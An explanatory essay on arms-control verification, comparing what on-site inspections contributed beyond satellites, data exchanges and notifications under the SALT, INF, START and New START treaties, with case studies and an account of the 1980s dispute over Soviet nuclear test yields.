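# What On-Site Arms Inspections Added Beyond Satellites and Other Remote Intelligence

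## How satellites, data exchange and inspectors worked together in the arms treaties

In an on-site inspection, officials from one country visit a place where another country keeps, makes or destroys weapons limited by a treaty, following rules the treaty sets. Soviet and American inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases and factories in 1988, and Russians and Americans continued the visits until 2020. During those years each side also watched the other with satellites, radars and listening stations, as it had long before 1988. Experts disagree about how much the visits added. Some hold that inspectors mostly confirmed what their governments already knew. Others say the visits provided facts that no satellite could, discouraged cheating, and kept two hostile militaries in contact. The same disagreement would arise over any treaty on artificial intelligence, because governments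 would have to decide whether observing data centers from outside was enough.

In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014), Edward Ifft, who negotiated arms treaties for the United States and was deputy director of its inspection agency, distinguishes monitoring from verification. Monitoring is gathering information relevant to a treaty, and verification is the political judgment on whether the other party is complying, though Ifft then uses the two words interchangeably. That judgment is never made with certainty. In the 1970s, American officials wanted high confidence that they would detect a militarily significant violation, meaning cheating large enough to change the military balance, in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted to catch smaller violations too. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report by the US Congressional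 Research Service, the two standards looked much alike when officials testified in support of an actual treaty.

### National technical means

The treaties call a state's own remote intelligence its "national technical means" of verification, or NTM. The term covers photographic satellites, radars, seismometers that detect nuclear tests, and equipment for intercepting signals. Both countries would run these systems even without a treaty, because they supply basic intelligence about the other's forces.

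NTM work best on large objects in the open. Ifft thinks satellites could confirm that a party had blown up a missile silo or cut up a bomber. During flight tests, missiles also broadcast measurements of their performance, called telemetry. From these, the other side's analysts could work out a missile's launch weight, how long its engines burned, and how often it manoeuvred to release a re-entry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead. The number of releases indicated the most warheads the missile might carry.

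Factories were harder to monitor. Before 1991, American analysts estimated Soviet missile production from outside. According to the Congressional Research Service, they had no continuous view of the plants, and the gates were so busy that analysts struggled to tell vehicles carrying treaty-limited missiles from other vehicles.

Remote observation also depends on the other side's restraint, since a roof or a jammer can defeat it. In the 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's NTM or conceal weapons in ways that impeded verification. The agreements did not specify which acts would break these promises. SALT II, in 1979, banned the encryption of telemetry where it would impede verification, but let the country running the test decide which data the other side needed. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty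 of 1991 (START I) removed that discretion by banning encryption on almost all flight tests and requiring the parties to exchange the telemetry tapes. The treaties also made weapons easier to recognise from above. SALT II required visible differences between similar weapons that fell under different limits, and START I required the parties to leave certain items on display for a time.

The last of these treaties, New START, signed in 2010, repeated both promises in its Article X, with exceptions for weather shelters and for "cover or concealment practices" at bases for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The treaty therefore protected satellite monitoring least at the bases where land-based missiles stood ready for use.

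### Three treaties and the access they gave

The SALT agreements relied on national technical means (NTM), such as satellites, and did not provide for inspectors. Moscow had refused inspectors since the 1940s, fearing that other governments would learn all they wanted about Soviet forces and then drop the question of disarmament, as its UN representative Jacob Malik argued in 1948. Mikhail Gorbachev reversed the policy in 1986 and 1987, and in an April 1987 speech in Prague accepted inspection even of missiles that would remain on combat duty, according to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*.

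The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States had to destroy 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. A total ban is the easiest limit to check, because any missile found after the deadline is a violation and nobody has to count the rest. The treaty nonetheless gave inspectors wide access. They could visit the sites that had housed the missiles to check the other side's data, and each country could keep a permanent team outside one factory in the other. Thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to monitor the gates of the Hercules plant, which had made the American Pershing II, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.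 The Americans chose Votkinsk, a town near the Urals then closed to foreigners, where the Soviet Union had built the SS-20. In 13 years the parties carried out 851 inspections, about 60 percent of them by Americans. Inspections continued until 2001, ten years after the last missile was eliminated, which the Arms Control Association thinks was probably "verification overkill".

START I limited each side's strategic weapons, those able to reach the other country's homeland, to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, with no more than 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. Checking a ceiling takes more information than checking a ban, and the treaty provided for twelve kinds of inspection. Up to 28 a year were short-notice visits under quotas: fifteen to check declared data or visit a few listed "suspect sites", ten to check the warheads on a missile, and three to confirm that closed facilities had stayed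 closed. Americans also remained at the Votkinsk gate, counting mobile missiles as they came out. START I entered into force in 1994 and expired on 5 December 2009.

New START took its place on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Both countries met the limits by the deadline of February 2018. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, of two types:

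- Ten could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, where the inspectors could also count the warheads on one missile.
- Eight could be Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, or at sites that a party had declared closed.

New START allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I. The Congressional Research Service considers the two quotas roughly equivalent, because a Type One inspection did two jobs that START I had counted separately, and because Russia by then had perhaps 34 inspectable facilities, compared with 60 earlier. But Americans no longer monitored the gate at Votkinsk, and New START had no suspect-site inspections, which Ifft says START I had never needed.

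*New START at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, explains that the parties monitored stored missiles but did not limit their number, and did not track warheads once they had been removed from deployed launchers. Either country could therefore have uploaded, meaning added stored warheads to missiles carrying fewer than they could hold. The inspectors' reports would not have covered the stockpile those warheads came from.

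### One missile, from factory to scrapyard

The easiest way to see how satellites, data exchange and inspectors worked together is to follow a single weapon, such as a mobile ICBM that Russia built at Votkinsk while New START was in full operation.

Russia had to notify the United States at least 48 hours before the missile left the factory. A notification is a message that a treaty requires when an item it limits moves or changes status. Russia also entered the missile's serial number, its unique identifier, in a shared database along with its intended location. The database was the core of each party's declaration, the data it handed over on the number, type and location of its limited items. Under the treaty, Russia could keep deployed mobile launchers only at ICBM bases and spare missiles only at listed kinds of facility, and a spare missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit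 between two of them. Every move from one facility to another required another notification and a database update. The two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the treaty's first eleven months.

American satellites photographed the same bases, depots and roads. They could not read serial numbers, but Russia had declared where its missiles were, so a missile seen anywhere else meant that something was wrong, however many Russia had in total. Looking for missiles in undeclared places was easier than counting them all.

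Inspectors then checked a sample of the missiles. They arrived on short notice, received the Russian figures for the site, and compared identifiers on the missiles with the list for that base. A missile whose number was not on the list should not have been there. On a Type One inspection, they could also choose a missile and count its warheads. Russia had to destroy retired missiles by an agreed procedure, and a Type Two inspection could confirm the result.

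Inspections at declared sites mainly tested whether what Russia had declared was true. Checking whether it had declared everything depended much more on satellites and other national technical means (NTM). Russia could have hidden an undeclared missile among the declared ones, where an inspector might have read its number, or at an undeclared site, where a satellite might have photographed it on the way in or out.

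New START monitoring was weakest at the missile factory. Under START I, Americans had counted missiles at the factory gate, but under New START they relied on Russia for each missile's first entry in the database. Critics objected that the United States could not be sure that Russia had given each missile its own number, or that it would not slip extra missiles into a base as launchers returned from an exercise, since Russia no longer had to announce such exercises. American negotiators answered that 15 years of START I had given them a good count of the existing force, and that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. At that rate, NTM could probably keep up. The answer was reasonable, but it relied on knowledge that earlier inspectors had helped to gather.

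### What "added value" means here

To find out what inspectors contributed, one has to compare three situations:

1. A government has NTM alone.
2. It has NTM together with the other side's declarations and notifications.
3. It has all of these and can send inspectors as well.

The added value of inspections is the difference between a treaty that includes them and one that relies only on national technical means (NTM), declarations and notifications, not the difference between having a treaty and having none.

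Praise for "verification" often fails to separate inspections from the treaties' other sources of information. In November 2009 Senator Jon Kyl warned that with the end of START I the United States would lose "a significant source of information" about Russian forces. He was right, but the loss included the database, the notifications and the telemetry tapes as well as the inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, valued New START because its monitoring regime gave visibility into Russia's arsenal. That regime also included more than inspections. The earlier report by the Congressional Research Service is more careful. It describes the START inspections as no "independent source of information", since their purpose was to confirm what NTM and the data exchanges had already supplied.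 It also states that the New START database, with its warhead figure for every deployed missile, would not have existed without the treaty. Readers who confuse these two points could credit inspectors with the whole database, or conclude that the treaty gave Washington no new information.

History offers rough examples of satellites working alone, with data exchange, and with both data exchange and inspectors. The SALT years come close to the first, though even then promises not to hide weapons or interfere with monitoring made the satellites' work easier. From 1988 to 2020 the two countries had all three. After inspectors stopped travelling, declarations and notifications continued for a short period, until Russia cut off that data too in 2023, as the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) records.

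The contributions of inspections and data exchange are hard to separate completely. Inspectors would have had little to check without a list of declared missiles. In turn, a government may declare its missiles honestly because inspectors could come and look, in which case part of the database's value belongs to the inspections. A test that removes only the inspectors may therefore understate what they contributed, especially in the first years after they leave, while the old declarations are still recent.

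Supporters have claimed five benefits for inspections. The first is confirmation, when a visit makes a government more confident in what it already believed from its own intelligence and the other side's data. The second is ground truth, meaning facts observed directly at the site, which can correct remote estimates as well as support them. The third is deterrence, because the inspected party may decide not to cheat if an inspector might find out. The fourth is predictability, the ability to foresee the size and make-up of the other side's forces some years ahead. Hyten attributed this to the treaty's limits, so it is not obvious that inspectors deserve the credit. The fifth is contacts, the working relations between the officers who inspected and those who escorted them. The Congressional Research Service reports that under START I these contacts eased suspicion and made misunderstandings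 less likely, although the inspections were not designed for that purpose.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits and its duties to declare, notify, admit inspectors and not interfere with the other side's satellites. According to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026), Washington had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits informally, and President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss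 Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

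## The argument that inspections only confirmed what satellites showed

The case against on-site inspections was made before they began. By July 1988, when American teams first flew to Soviet missile bases, several people with long experience of arms control had warned that the public expected too much of inspections. In January 1988, Halsted, who had run public affairs at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that many Americans took "verification" to mean "inspection". *Beware the Trojan Horse of INF ‘Inspections’*, by Sidney Graybeal and Michael Krepon, followed a few months later. Graybeal had been the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments took up complaints about the SALT agreements, and Krepon was an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment. The physicist Allan Krass had already covered the technical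 side in 1985 in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a book on verification from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

Their argument has four steps:

1. Satellites can count the weapons that matter most, because missile silos, submarines and bombers are large.
2. Inspectors go only to places the other side has declared, under rules it has accepted.
3. A government that means to cheat will do it somewhere else.
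4. Inspectors therefore see only what their own government already knows.

None of the sceptics put it this baldly, and each made exceptions that turn out to matter.

### How the sceptics argued it

Even people who wanted inspectors agreed that satellites could count the main weapons. In *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, Shearer (1985), an American air force colonel, argued for inspections but accepted that the United States could confirm from a distance how many silos, submarines and strategic bombers the Soviet Union had, and even whether it had mobile ICBMs. Graybeal and Krepon added that Washington had exclusive control of its own satellites, whereas a closed society could manipulate what its visitors saw. Halsted cited Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Smith testified that he would rather monitor that treaty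 by national technical means (NTM) than by inspection, because inspections could raise ambiguities.

The rules of the INF Treaty show how much the host knew in advance. According to Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, inspectors on a short-notice visit announced themselves at least 16 hours before landing and named the site they wanted between four and 24 hours after landing. The host then had one hour to stop any missile from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Up to ten inspectors had a day to look around, but only at sites listed in the treaty's data, within the listed boundaries, and in spaces large enough to hold a banned item. Escorts stayed with them and operated the cameras.

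Krass pointed out that routine visits to declared sites cannot rule out clandestine ones or establish that the original declaration was complete. A government could destroy chemical weapons at a declared plant exactly as a treaty required while keeping another stock it had never declared. He also doubted that a right to demand entry elsewhere would help much, since no state would admit inspectors it expected to expose a violation. Graybeal and Krepon cited Germany after the First World War, where more than 1,000 inspectors made hundreds of visits and still could not ensure that the defeated country kept to the Treaty of Versailles.

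They also argued that inspections give the most authoritative information when the visiting government already has good data of its own, because the host then finds it harder to stage anything, and the least reliable information when those data are weak. This is a problem for anyone who hopes inspectors will fill gaps in intelligence.

In August 1985 a CIA official raised a different objection, suggesting that a treaty requiring inspectors may be the wrong treaty. In a note sent to the agency's director with a copy of Shearer's monograph, the official asked why anyone dealing with a country so hostile and secretive would want limits so sweeping or detailed that only inspectors could check them. The official added that there were answers, but "they don't make me feel so good".

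Most of the published criticism concerned challenge inspections, which a party demands at undeclared places where it suspects cheating. Krass wrote that his critique did not extend to routine monitoring of declared facilities. Graybeal and Krepon saw "clear benefits" in inspecting the plants that build nuclear weapons, since a country would find it hard to make modern weapons in secret, and its commanders would lose confidence in missiles kept in poor hidden storage. They opposed challenge inspections partly because Soviet inspectors could use them to get into sensitive American installations. People who cite the sceptics of the 1980s as believing that inspections added nothing are therefore overstating their argument.

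### When a clean inspection should reassure

The sceptics also warned that a visit that finds nothing can do harm. Graybeal and Krepon expected challenge inspections to "generate a false sense of security". Halsted, by contrast, thought that if satellites had raised a suspicion and a challenge inspection then found nothing wrong, Washington might well conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence, and so trust them less than before.

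Krass calculated how little an inspection that found nothing could prove in one case. Suppose seismometers register a small tremor in Soviet Central Asia, and American inspectors go there to find out whether it was an earthquake or a secret nuclear test. Only drilling could settle the matter for certain, and the remote data would at best narrow the search to about 100 square kilometres. The shattered rock around a five-kiloton explosion would lie under about 0.4 square kilometres, so a single hole would have one chance in 250 of hitting it. The inspectors would have to drill 125 holes for an even chance and 225 for a 90 percent chance. Krass cautioned against taking the calculation too seriously, because aftershocks might help to locate the cavity. Still, a team that drilled twenty holes and found nothing would have learned very little.

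Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a clean result should reassure. Suppose a government is 90 percent confident that the other side is complying. Suppose also that a compliant country always passes inspection, which is generous, since honest hosts sometimes produce ambiguities too. If *q* is the chance that a cheater would pass, then after a clean result the government's confidence should be

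0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × *q*)

If 900 of 1,000 countries comply and 100 cheat, and every compliant country passes inspection, then confidence that a country is complying starts at 90 percent. When cheaters pass 70 percent of the time, 900 of the 970 clean results come from compliant countries, so a clean result raises confidence to about 93 percent. When cheaters pass only 35 percent of the time, the share is 900 of 935, and confidence rises to about 96 percent.

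A government that overrates its inspection will be too confident after a clean result. If it believes that cheaters pass 35 percent of the time when they really pass 70 percent, it will estimate the remaining risk of cheating at just under 4 percent, when the risk is just over 7 percent. If a cheater would keep everything at sites that inspectors never enter, its chance of passing, *q*, is 100 percent, and a clean result should leave confidence in compliance unchanged at 90 percent.

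More visits do not necessarily help. If each visit had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a cheater, ten clean results in a row would raise confidence above 99 percent. But the 70 percent chance of escaping detection could instead mean that seven in ten cheaters hide their weapons where inspectors never go. Those cheaters would pass every visit, and confidence would stay at about 93 percent. The value of *q* depends partly on how many items inspectors sample, but sampling at declared sites cannot find a missile kept somewhere else.

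The formula also accounts for Halsted's worry. Suppose that suspicious satellite photographs cut Washington's confidence from 90 to 50 percent and prompted the inspection. A clean result then raises confidence to only 59 percent with the weaker inspection and 74 percent with the better one. Washington ends up less confident than it was before the photographs, but the photographs caused that drop and the inspection reversed part of it.

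### Three cases and who found them

Critics of inspection have three well-documented cases to draw on, one of which may not have been a violation in law.

The first case began in July 1983, when an American spy satellite detected a radar ten storeys high near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. Krasnoyarsk is deep in the interior, about 2,300 miles from Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*, construction had gone on for several years before the satellite detected it, so remote intelligence was late even with a structure that large. Moscow insisted that the radar tracked objects in space. But in an internal note of December 1986, since published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev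 conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced the wrong way.

In September 1987 the Soviets let a group of US congressmen spend four hours at the site. The congressmen then announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). This is the clearest real example of the false reassurance that the sceptics feared. The visitors had filmed empty interiors, which showed how far the Soviets were from having a working radar, something satellites could not show. But the radar was illegal because of its location and orientation, both of which satellites could photograph. A commercial satellite photograph that *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed that April had already appeared to confirm the American charge, as Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) noted.

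The congressmen were on an invited tour and were not trained inspectors working under a treaty, so the episode is only limited evidence against inspections. Their verdict also did not persuade their colleagues. The House of Representatives had voted 416 to 0 in May that the radar was a violation, and on 16 September, about a week after the delegation reported, the Senate repeated its demand that Moscow dismantle it, according to a document at the Reagan Library (1987). American diplomats told Moscow that there would be no START agreement until it corrected the violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to his parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The case had rested on satellite evidence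 for six years, much as Gerard Smith would have expected of his treaty.

The second case involved the SS-23, a mobile missile with a range of about 300 miles, which the INF Treaty banned. When the treaty was signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union declared 200 SS-23s, and it raised the figure to 239 before the treaty took effect. Richter records that the inspections of summer 1988 generally confirmed the declared data. Inspectors also watched the eliminations, which matched the declarations. The SS-23 eliminations ended on 27 October 1989, according to an official history of the American inspection agency hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. In March 1990, the United States learned that three Soviet allies, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, also had SS-23s. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 missiles, 24 to each country, two years before signing the treaty, according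 to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997).

Accounts of the discovery conflict:

- A Newsday story in the Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990) credited an American military mission, which had photographed what looked like a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings while travelling through the country by car.
- Three weeks later, an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990) had Washington questioning Moscow only after an East German news report, and described American officials as disconcerted by missiles they had not known about.
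- Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, gave the credit to the East Germans themselves, who announced that they were destroying some of the missiles. Henry Hyde was the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, and he told Congress that the United States had "no inkling" until then.

If the Newsday account is right, people on the ground found the missiles. None of these versions has a satellite or an INF inspector finding them. The "military mission" was almost certainly the US Military Liaison Mission, a unit that dated from 1947 and never had more than 14 accredited members. Its members wore American uniforms, carried Soviet passes and could travel through most of East Germany. The U.S. Army's *US Military Liaison Mission ends October 3 1990* calls them "licensed spies". INF inspectors had no such freedom. By Richter's figures, they checked six Soviet missile bases in East Germany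 in 1988, but the treaty bound only Washington and Moscow and gave inspectors no right to enter an East German base.

The inspectors had therefore confirmed what arms controllers call the correctness of the Soviet declaration, but they could not check its completeness. Whether the declaration was incomplete is itself arguable, because the treaty did not cover missiles transferred before it was signed, as the Associated Press explained. Hyde accepted that transfers on those dates technically broke no rule. He complained instead that Soviet officials had kept quiet when they revised their count from 200 to 239, which denied the Senate a fact it needed when it voted on the treaty.

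The last case, the Russian 9M729 ground-launched cruise missile, was a plain violation in the judgment of every American administration that examined it. American officials first had concerns about the missile in 2008, seven years after INF inspections had ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. In 2018 Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, described how Russia had disguised it. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty permitted for a weapon meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful by itself. An observer had to follow both series and recognise that the missile was the same to see that Russia had a banned weapon.

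Washington has not published how it did this. It gave Moscow the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, and a satellite could hardly have supplied all of that. But the evidence came from U.S. intelligence, without help from inspectors. Continued inspections probably would not have caught the missile either. Inspectors could visit only listed sites, and the permanent monitoring Richter describes was at plants that assembled ballistic missile stages, so it would not have covered a cruise missile factory. When Russia offered to display the 9M729 in January 2019, Andrea Thompson, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, replied that inspecting the missile could not confirm how far it flew.

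### Replies to the argument

The record on catching cheats favours the sceptics, since inspectors found none of the three. But the record is thin, because the ABM Treaty provided for no inspectors and INF inspections had ended before Washington noticed the 9M729. Only the SS-23s tested inspectors who were at work, and satellites missed those missiles too. If inspections lead a cheater to avoid declared sites, inspectors will find nothing there, so one would expect an empty record from either a useless inspection system or a successful one.

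Shearer's strongest point was that satellites could see what the early treaties limited largely because negotiators had chosen limits that satellites could check. The SALT agreements limited launchers, which are visible from space, and left most of the rest unrestricted. Both countries responded by putting more warheads on each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three and the submarine-launched Poseidon nine or ten, and neither violated SALT I. SALT II would have required the Soviets to dismantle 250 launchers but let them keep the missiles and warheads. Relying on satellites also added to the cost of weapons. The United States planned to move its new MX missile among many shelters, with roof ports so that satellites could look inside, and with barriers and storage rules to prevent cheating on the count. These provisions were meant to set a standard for the Soviets if they built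 a similar system. Shearer estimated their cost at several billion dollars, most of which he thought suitable inspections would have saved.

The claim that satellites could see what mattered no longer held once treaties limited warheads themselves, because launchers and flight tests do not show how many warheads a particular missile is currently carrying. Two retired generals, Roland Lajoie and Gregory Govan, wrote in Defense One (2020) that counting deployed warheads under New START "simply isn't possible without on-site inspections". Both had directed the American inspection agency, so they were not neutral, but the sceptics had no answer on this point.

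Inspectors went only where the other side had agreed to let them go, but the host did not know which site they would choose. Once they had chosen, it had an hour to freeze all missile movement there, which was too little time to hide a serious violation. A cheater would have had to keep illegal missiles away from declared bases permanently, and so would have faced the cost and doubtful reliability that Graybeal and Krepon themselves described.

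The prediction that a cheater will cheat elsewhere also leaves out the satellites, which cover the undeclared places that inspectors cannot enter. A country facing both satellites and inspectors has fewer hiding places, which is how *q* might fall from 70 percent to 35 in the Bayesian example. The generals made a similar argument in Defense One, that every means of gathering information improves all the others. This reasoning failed with the SS-23s, which sat on an ally's bases. Inspectors could not enter those bases, and American analysts, as far as anyone has said, were not searching them for the missiles.

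Washington knew some of what inspectors checked only because the Soviets had declared it. Hyde pointed out that the Pentagon's 1988 handbook on Soviet forces put the number of SS-23s at "over 75", whereas the Soviets declared 239. Even allowing for the caution in "over", American intelligence had not known the figure that inspectors went to check. Until they checked it, Washington had only the word of a government it distrusted. Also in 1988, joint measurement of nuclear tests settled a dispute that remote instruments had left open.

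A government may also have intelligence that it cannot use. Shearer recalled that during the Cuban missile crisis, photographs of the launch sites did most to convince the American public and the United Nations. When the proof comes from a spy, he argued, a government may be able to do no more than ask for an explanation, whereas a confirmed finding by inspectors can support a much stronger response. The case of Russia's 9M729 missile partly supports his argument. Washington accused Russia of a treaty violation in 2014 without naming the missile, and Moscow acknowledged that it existed only after the Americans published its designation in late 2017. An inspector who had seen the missile up close could have settled the question of its existence sooner, though the dispute over its range would have continued.

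Even a refused inspection yields information. Krass, a critic of challenge inspections, quoted an American account of their planning that described the visit as a "trigger mechanism" and did not expect it to gather much. The planners assumed that a guilty government would refuse entry, and that the refusal would itself be the breach. Krass rightly added that innocent governments also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets, and that a hostile government might demand visits just to embarrass its rival. A refusal is therefore some evidence of guilt, but weaker evidence than the planners assumed.

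### Krepon in 1988 and in 2020

In 2020, Krepon, one of the original sceptics, defended inspections in *The Waning of On-Site Inspections and Strategic Seychel*. New START was due to expire the following February, and the Trump administration had not yet accepted Russia's offer to extend it. Krepon argued that American success had never come from any one method of collecting data, and that the "secret sauce" was the combination. He wrote that remote monitoring was good but better with inspections, and that removing inspectors would make every other method less effective.

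Krepon's later view is consistent with what he and Graybeal wrote in 1988. They also thought that inspections worked best alongside independent intelligence, and they advised Washington to seek routine inspection rights at the points where new weapons were produced and deployed. START I largely took that approach, so Krepon was later defending, to a fair extent, a system he had recommended.

Krepon gave inspections more weight in 2020 than he had in 1988. The 1988 article called them "far less authoritative and valuable" than satellites, popular for political reasons, and likely to offer the Soviets openings for mischief and misinformation. By 2020 he held that they had enabled "the greatest strides" in reducing nuclear dangers, and that the officers who carried them out had built a professional camaraderie. Experience probably accounts for much of this change. The 1988 warnings came before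 the first INF inspection, and the harassment that Graybeal and Krepon feared did not become the rule. But the 2020 essay does not mention the earlier article, and Krepon was willing to bet that nobody who thought inspections unnecessary had any experience of treaty monitoring. Graybeal, his 1988 co-author, had worked on verification for more than thirty years and had rated inspections low, though he never called them unnecessary.

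The essay also offers little evidence. It relies on the testimony of people who ran inspections and does not describe a case where inspectors learned something that satellites had missed. Its one suggestive fact is that Washington discovered the banned Russian missile after INF inspections had stopped, but that timing proves little.

The sceptical position returned in a different form in November 2025, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposed verifying a future nuclear agreement by remote sensing alone, with each side cooperating to make its forces easier to observe. It gave as reasons that Russia opposes intrusive inspections and that a successor as robust as New START was unlikely in the near term, and did not claim that inspectors had been redundant. The system would succeed if it immediately revealed a change in nuclear posture or a significant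 build-up above the limits. That is close to the standard American officials set in the 1970s, when they had only satellites.

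## The 1988 nuclear test measurements: confirmation that settled a dispute

The sceptics rated inspections low partly because confirmation is of little use to a government that trusts its own intelligence. It can be more useful when a government's analysts disagree about what their intelligence means. In the 1980s, seismometers around the world recorded every large underground nuclear explosion in the Soviet Union, yet American officials and scientists argued for years over how powerful those explosions were. Washington withdrew its accusation of Soviet cheating only after American technicians went to Kazakhstan and measured a test from about ten metres away.

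### The limit and the charge

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary insisted on it. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits. The treaty applied to tests from 31 March 1976. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

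The treaty also required the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area after ratification, so that each could calibrate its seismic estimates of the other's tests. But the United States did not ratify it. Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban on testing, and Ronald Reagan wanted stricter verification first. Both countries said they would respect the limit anyway, though they did not exchange the data until June 1988.

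Meanwhile, some American estimates of Soviet tests were alarming. *Alarming Soviet Developments*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, put the yield of a test on 14 September 1980 at 320 to 640 kilotons. In January 1984 Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. The same finding (Reagan Library, 1984) called the evidence "ambiguous" and said the government had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion". After another year of tests, officials confirmed the charge in *NSDD 161*, a formerly secret White House directive.

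### From tremor to kilotons

Analysts estimate the yield of a distant explosion in two steps. They first measure the seismic waves at many stations and average the results into a magnitude. They usually use P waves, the compression waves that arrive first, and call the result *m*b. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, using a formula derived from explosions whose yields they know:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log *Y*

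Here *Y* is the yield in kilotons, the logarithm is to base 10, and *a* and *b* depend on the place. Washington kept its own constants secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published values for the main American and Soviet test sites:

- Nevada: *m*b = 3.92 + 0.81 × log *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: *m*b = 4.45 + 0.75 × log *Y*

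A magnitude 6.0 explosion in Nevada would have a yield of about 370 kilotons, since log *Y* is (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or 2.57. At Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, the same magnitude would indicate a yield of about 117 kilotons, since log *Y* is (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or 2.07. The first yield is more than twice the legal limit, while the second is within it.

The difference comes from the rock deep below the sites. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, the Nevada site lies in a geologically young region above unusually hot and possibly partly molten rock, which absorbs much of the P-wave energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits P waves strongly. American analysts had derived their formula from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the deep rock is also hot,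 so without a correction they overestimated Soviet yields. They had known of the problem since the 1960s. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

To allow for the rock, analysts subtract a number, called the bias correction, from each Soviet magnitude before they apply the Nevada formula. Most of the dispute was about the size of this correction. In 1977 scientists advising the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests agreed unanimously that a correction was needed, but they recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested because they wanted to be sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 and the right one for Semipalatinsk at about 0.45. With the published formula, a correction of 0.2 puts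 the magnitude 6.0 explosion at about 209 kilotons, which is a violation, while a correction of 0.45 puts it at about 103 kilotons, which is legal.

Evernden, a government seismologist, and Marsh, a defense analyst, checked the larger figure against Rayleigh waves, which travel along the earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock. They calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions from both P waves and Rayleigh waves. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh waves. A correction of 0.2 did not remove the disagreement, but 0.45 nearly did for Semipalatinsk. A separate method based on the travel times of P waves also gave 0.45.

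Even with the larger correction, the biggest Semipalatinsk tests since 1978 came out at between 155 and 195 kilotons, so the result did not completely clear the Soviets. Evernden and Marsh thought that the local rock or small errors in the formula might explain the excess, but they accepted that the tests might have been somewhat over the limit.

Even with a perfect correction, some tests would have appeared to break the limit, because every measurement has random error and about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure above it. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit, depending on the method, and that the same methods put about as many American tests above it.

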